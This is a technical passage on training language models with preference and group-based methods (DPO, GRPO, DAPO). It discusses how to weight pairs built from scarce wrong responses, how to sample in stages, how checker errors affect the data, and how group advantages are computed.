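A strict cap discards what the model could learn from comparing a wrong response with other correct ones. A developer can instead keep all the pairs and divide each pair's weight by the number of pairs that contain its wrong response. If "398" is in seven pairs, each counts for a seventh, so the total push on "398" at the start of a round is the same as from one pair. Processing all seven pairs takes more computing time than using a strict cap. With either method, the round changes the policy less, which is appropriate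 when it has only 80 mistakes to learn from.

Sampling more outputs is the only one of these remedies that produces new examples of the current model's mistakes. It can be practical for short responses. At the speed of the SPIN experiment, generating 100,000 samples would take 2.9 hours on eight GPUs, though long chains of reasoning would take much longer.

Real prompts differ in difficulty, so it makes sense to sample in stages. The developer can take eight samples of every prompt, then continue only with prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. This sampling needs a limit, since some prompts will never yield the missing kind of answer. After 100 correct answers and no incorrect ones, the pass rate is above 97% with 95% confidence, and the developer can drop the prompt. After 100 incorrect answers in a row, the problem probably needs an outside or synthesized solution.

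Extra samples don't correct a faulty checker. With a checker error rate of 2%, two thirds of the apparent mistakes would still be correct outputs, however many samples the developer took. It is therefore better to improve the checker before taking more samples.

Pooling requires almost no extra data collection, and it was the best option for training reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. It is riskier for training the policy itself, because DPO can keep lowering the probability of responses that the policy has almost stopped generating. A developer can reduce this risk by computing the current probability of each old response and dropping those that have become very unlikely. This takes one pass through the model per response, which uses much less compute than generating a new one. The developer can then pair the remaining wrong responses with new correct ones. DRIFT reused its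 rejected responses in such pairs for five rounds without a collapse, although it didn't filter them.

Reweighting can also correct an imbalance between prompts. When a loop forms every possible pair of good and bad responses, evenly split prompts produce more pairs than lopsided ones and so have more influence on training. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs from its prompt gives every prompt the same total weight. This needs no extra sampling, but it also increases the influence of a response that is the only one marked wrong for its prompt, which is more likely to be a checker's mistake. IPO and soft labels can limit how far such a mistake moves the model, but they don't supply other examples to offset it.

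### Uniform groups in reinforcement learning

GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method, has a similar problem without forming pairs. Uniform groups give it no signal, and lopsided groups give their rarer responses a much larger push. In its standard form, the push on a response is proportional to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If seven responses are right and one is wrong, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each right response then has an advantage of 0.38, and the wrong one −2.65. The wrong response therefore has seven times as much weight in the update as each right one, the same ratio as in a DPO round that pairs it with all seven.

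GRPO usually makes only a few updates before it draws new samples, so a single wrong response has a large influence for a short time, whereas a preference loop may train on the same response for several epochs. GRPO therefore gives the model less opportunity to memorise individual responses, but it has to sample far more often.

DAPO resamples until every group in the batch contains both correct and wrong responses, which takes much more computation in late rounds. With eight samples per prompt and a pass rate of 99%, a batch of 256 prompts contains about 20 of these mixed groups. Filling all 256 places requires about 3,300 prompts, or 26,500 responses. Each update is then less noisy because it draws on 256 groups instead of 20. Resampling doesn't change the balance within a group, though, and nearly all the groups that DAPO keeps at this pass rate still have exactly one wrong response.

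A developer could instead skip the uniform groups and accept a smaller batch. This avoids the extra sampling for that update, but the 20 remaining groups give a noisier update direction, so the learning rate should probably be lower. A third option is to draw more samples per prompt, but the evidence for it is weak. When Rao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, average accuracy was 33.4% with two samples per prompt, 32.6% with four, 34.8% with eight and 34.3% with 16.
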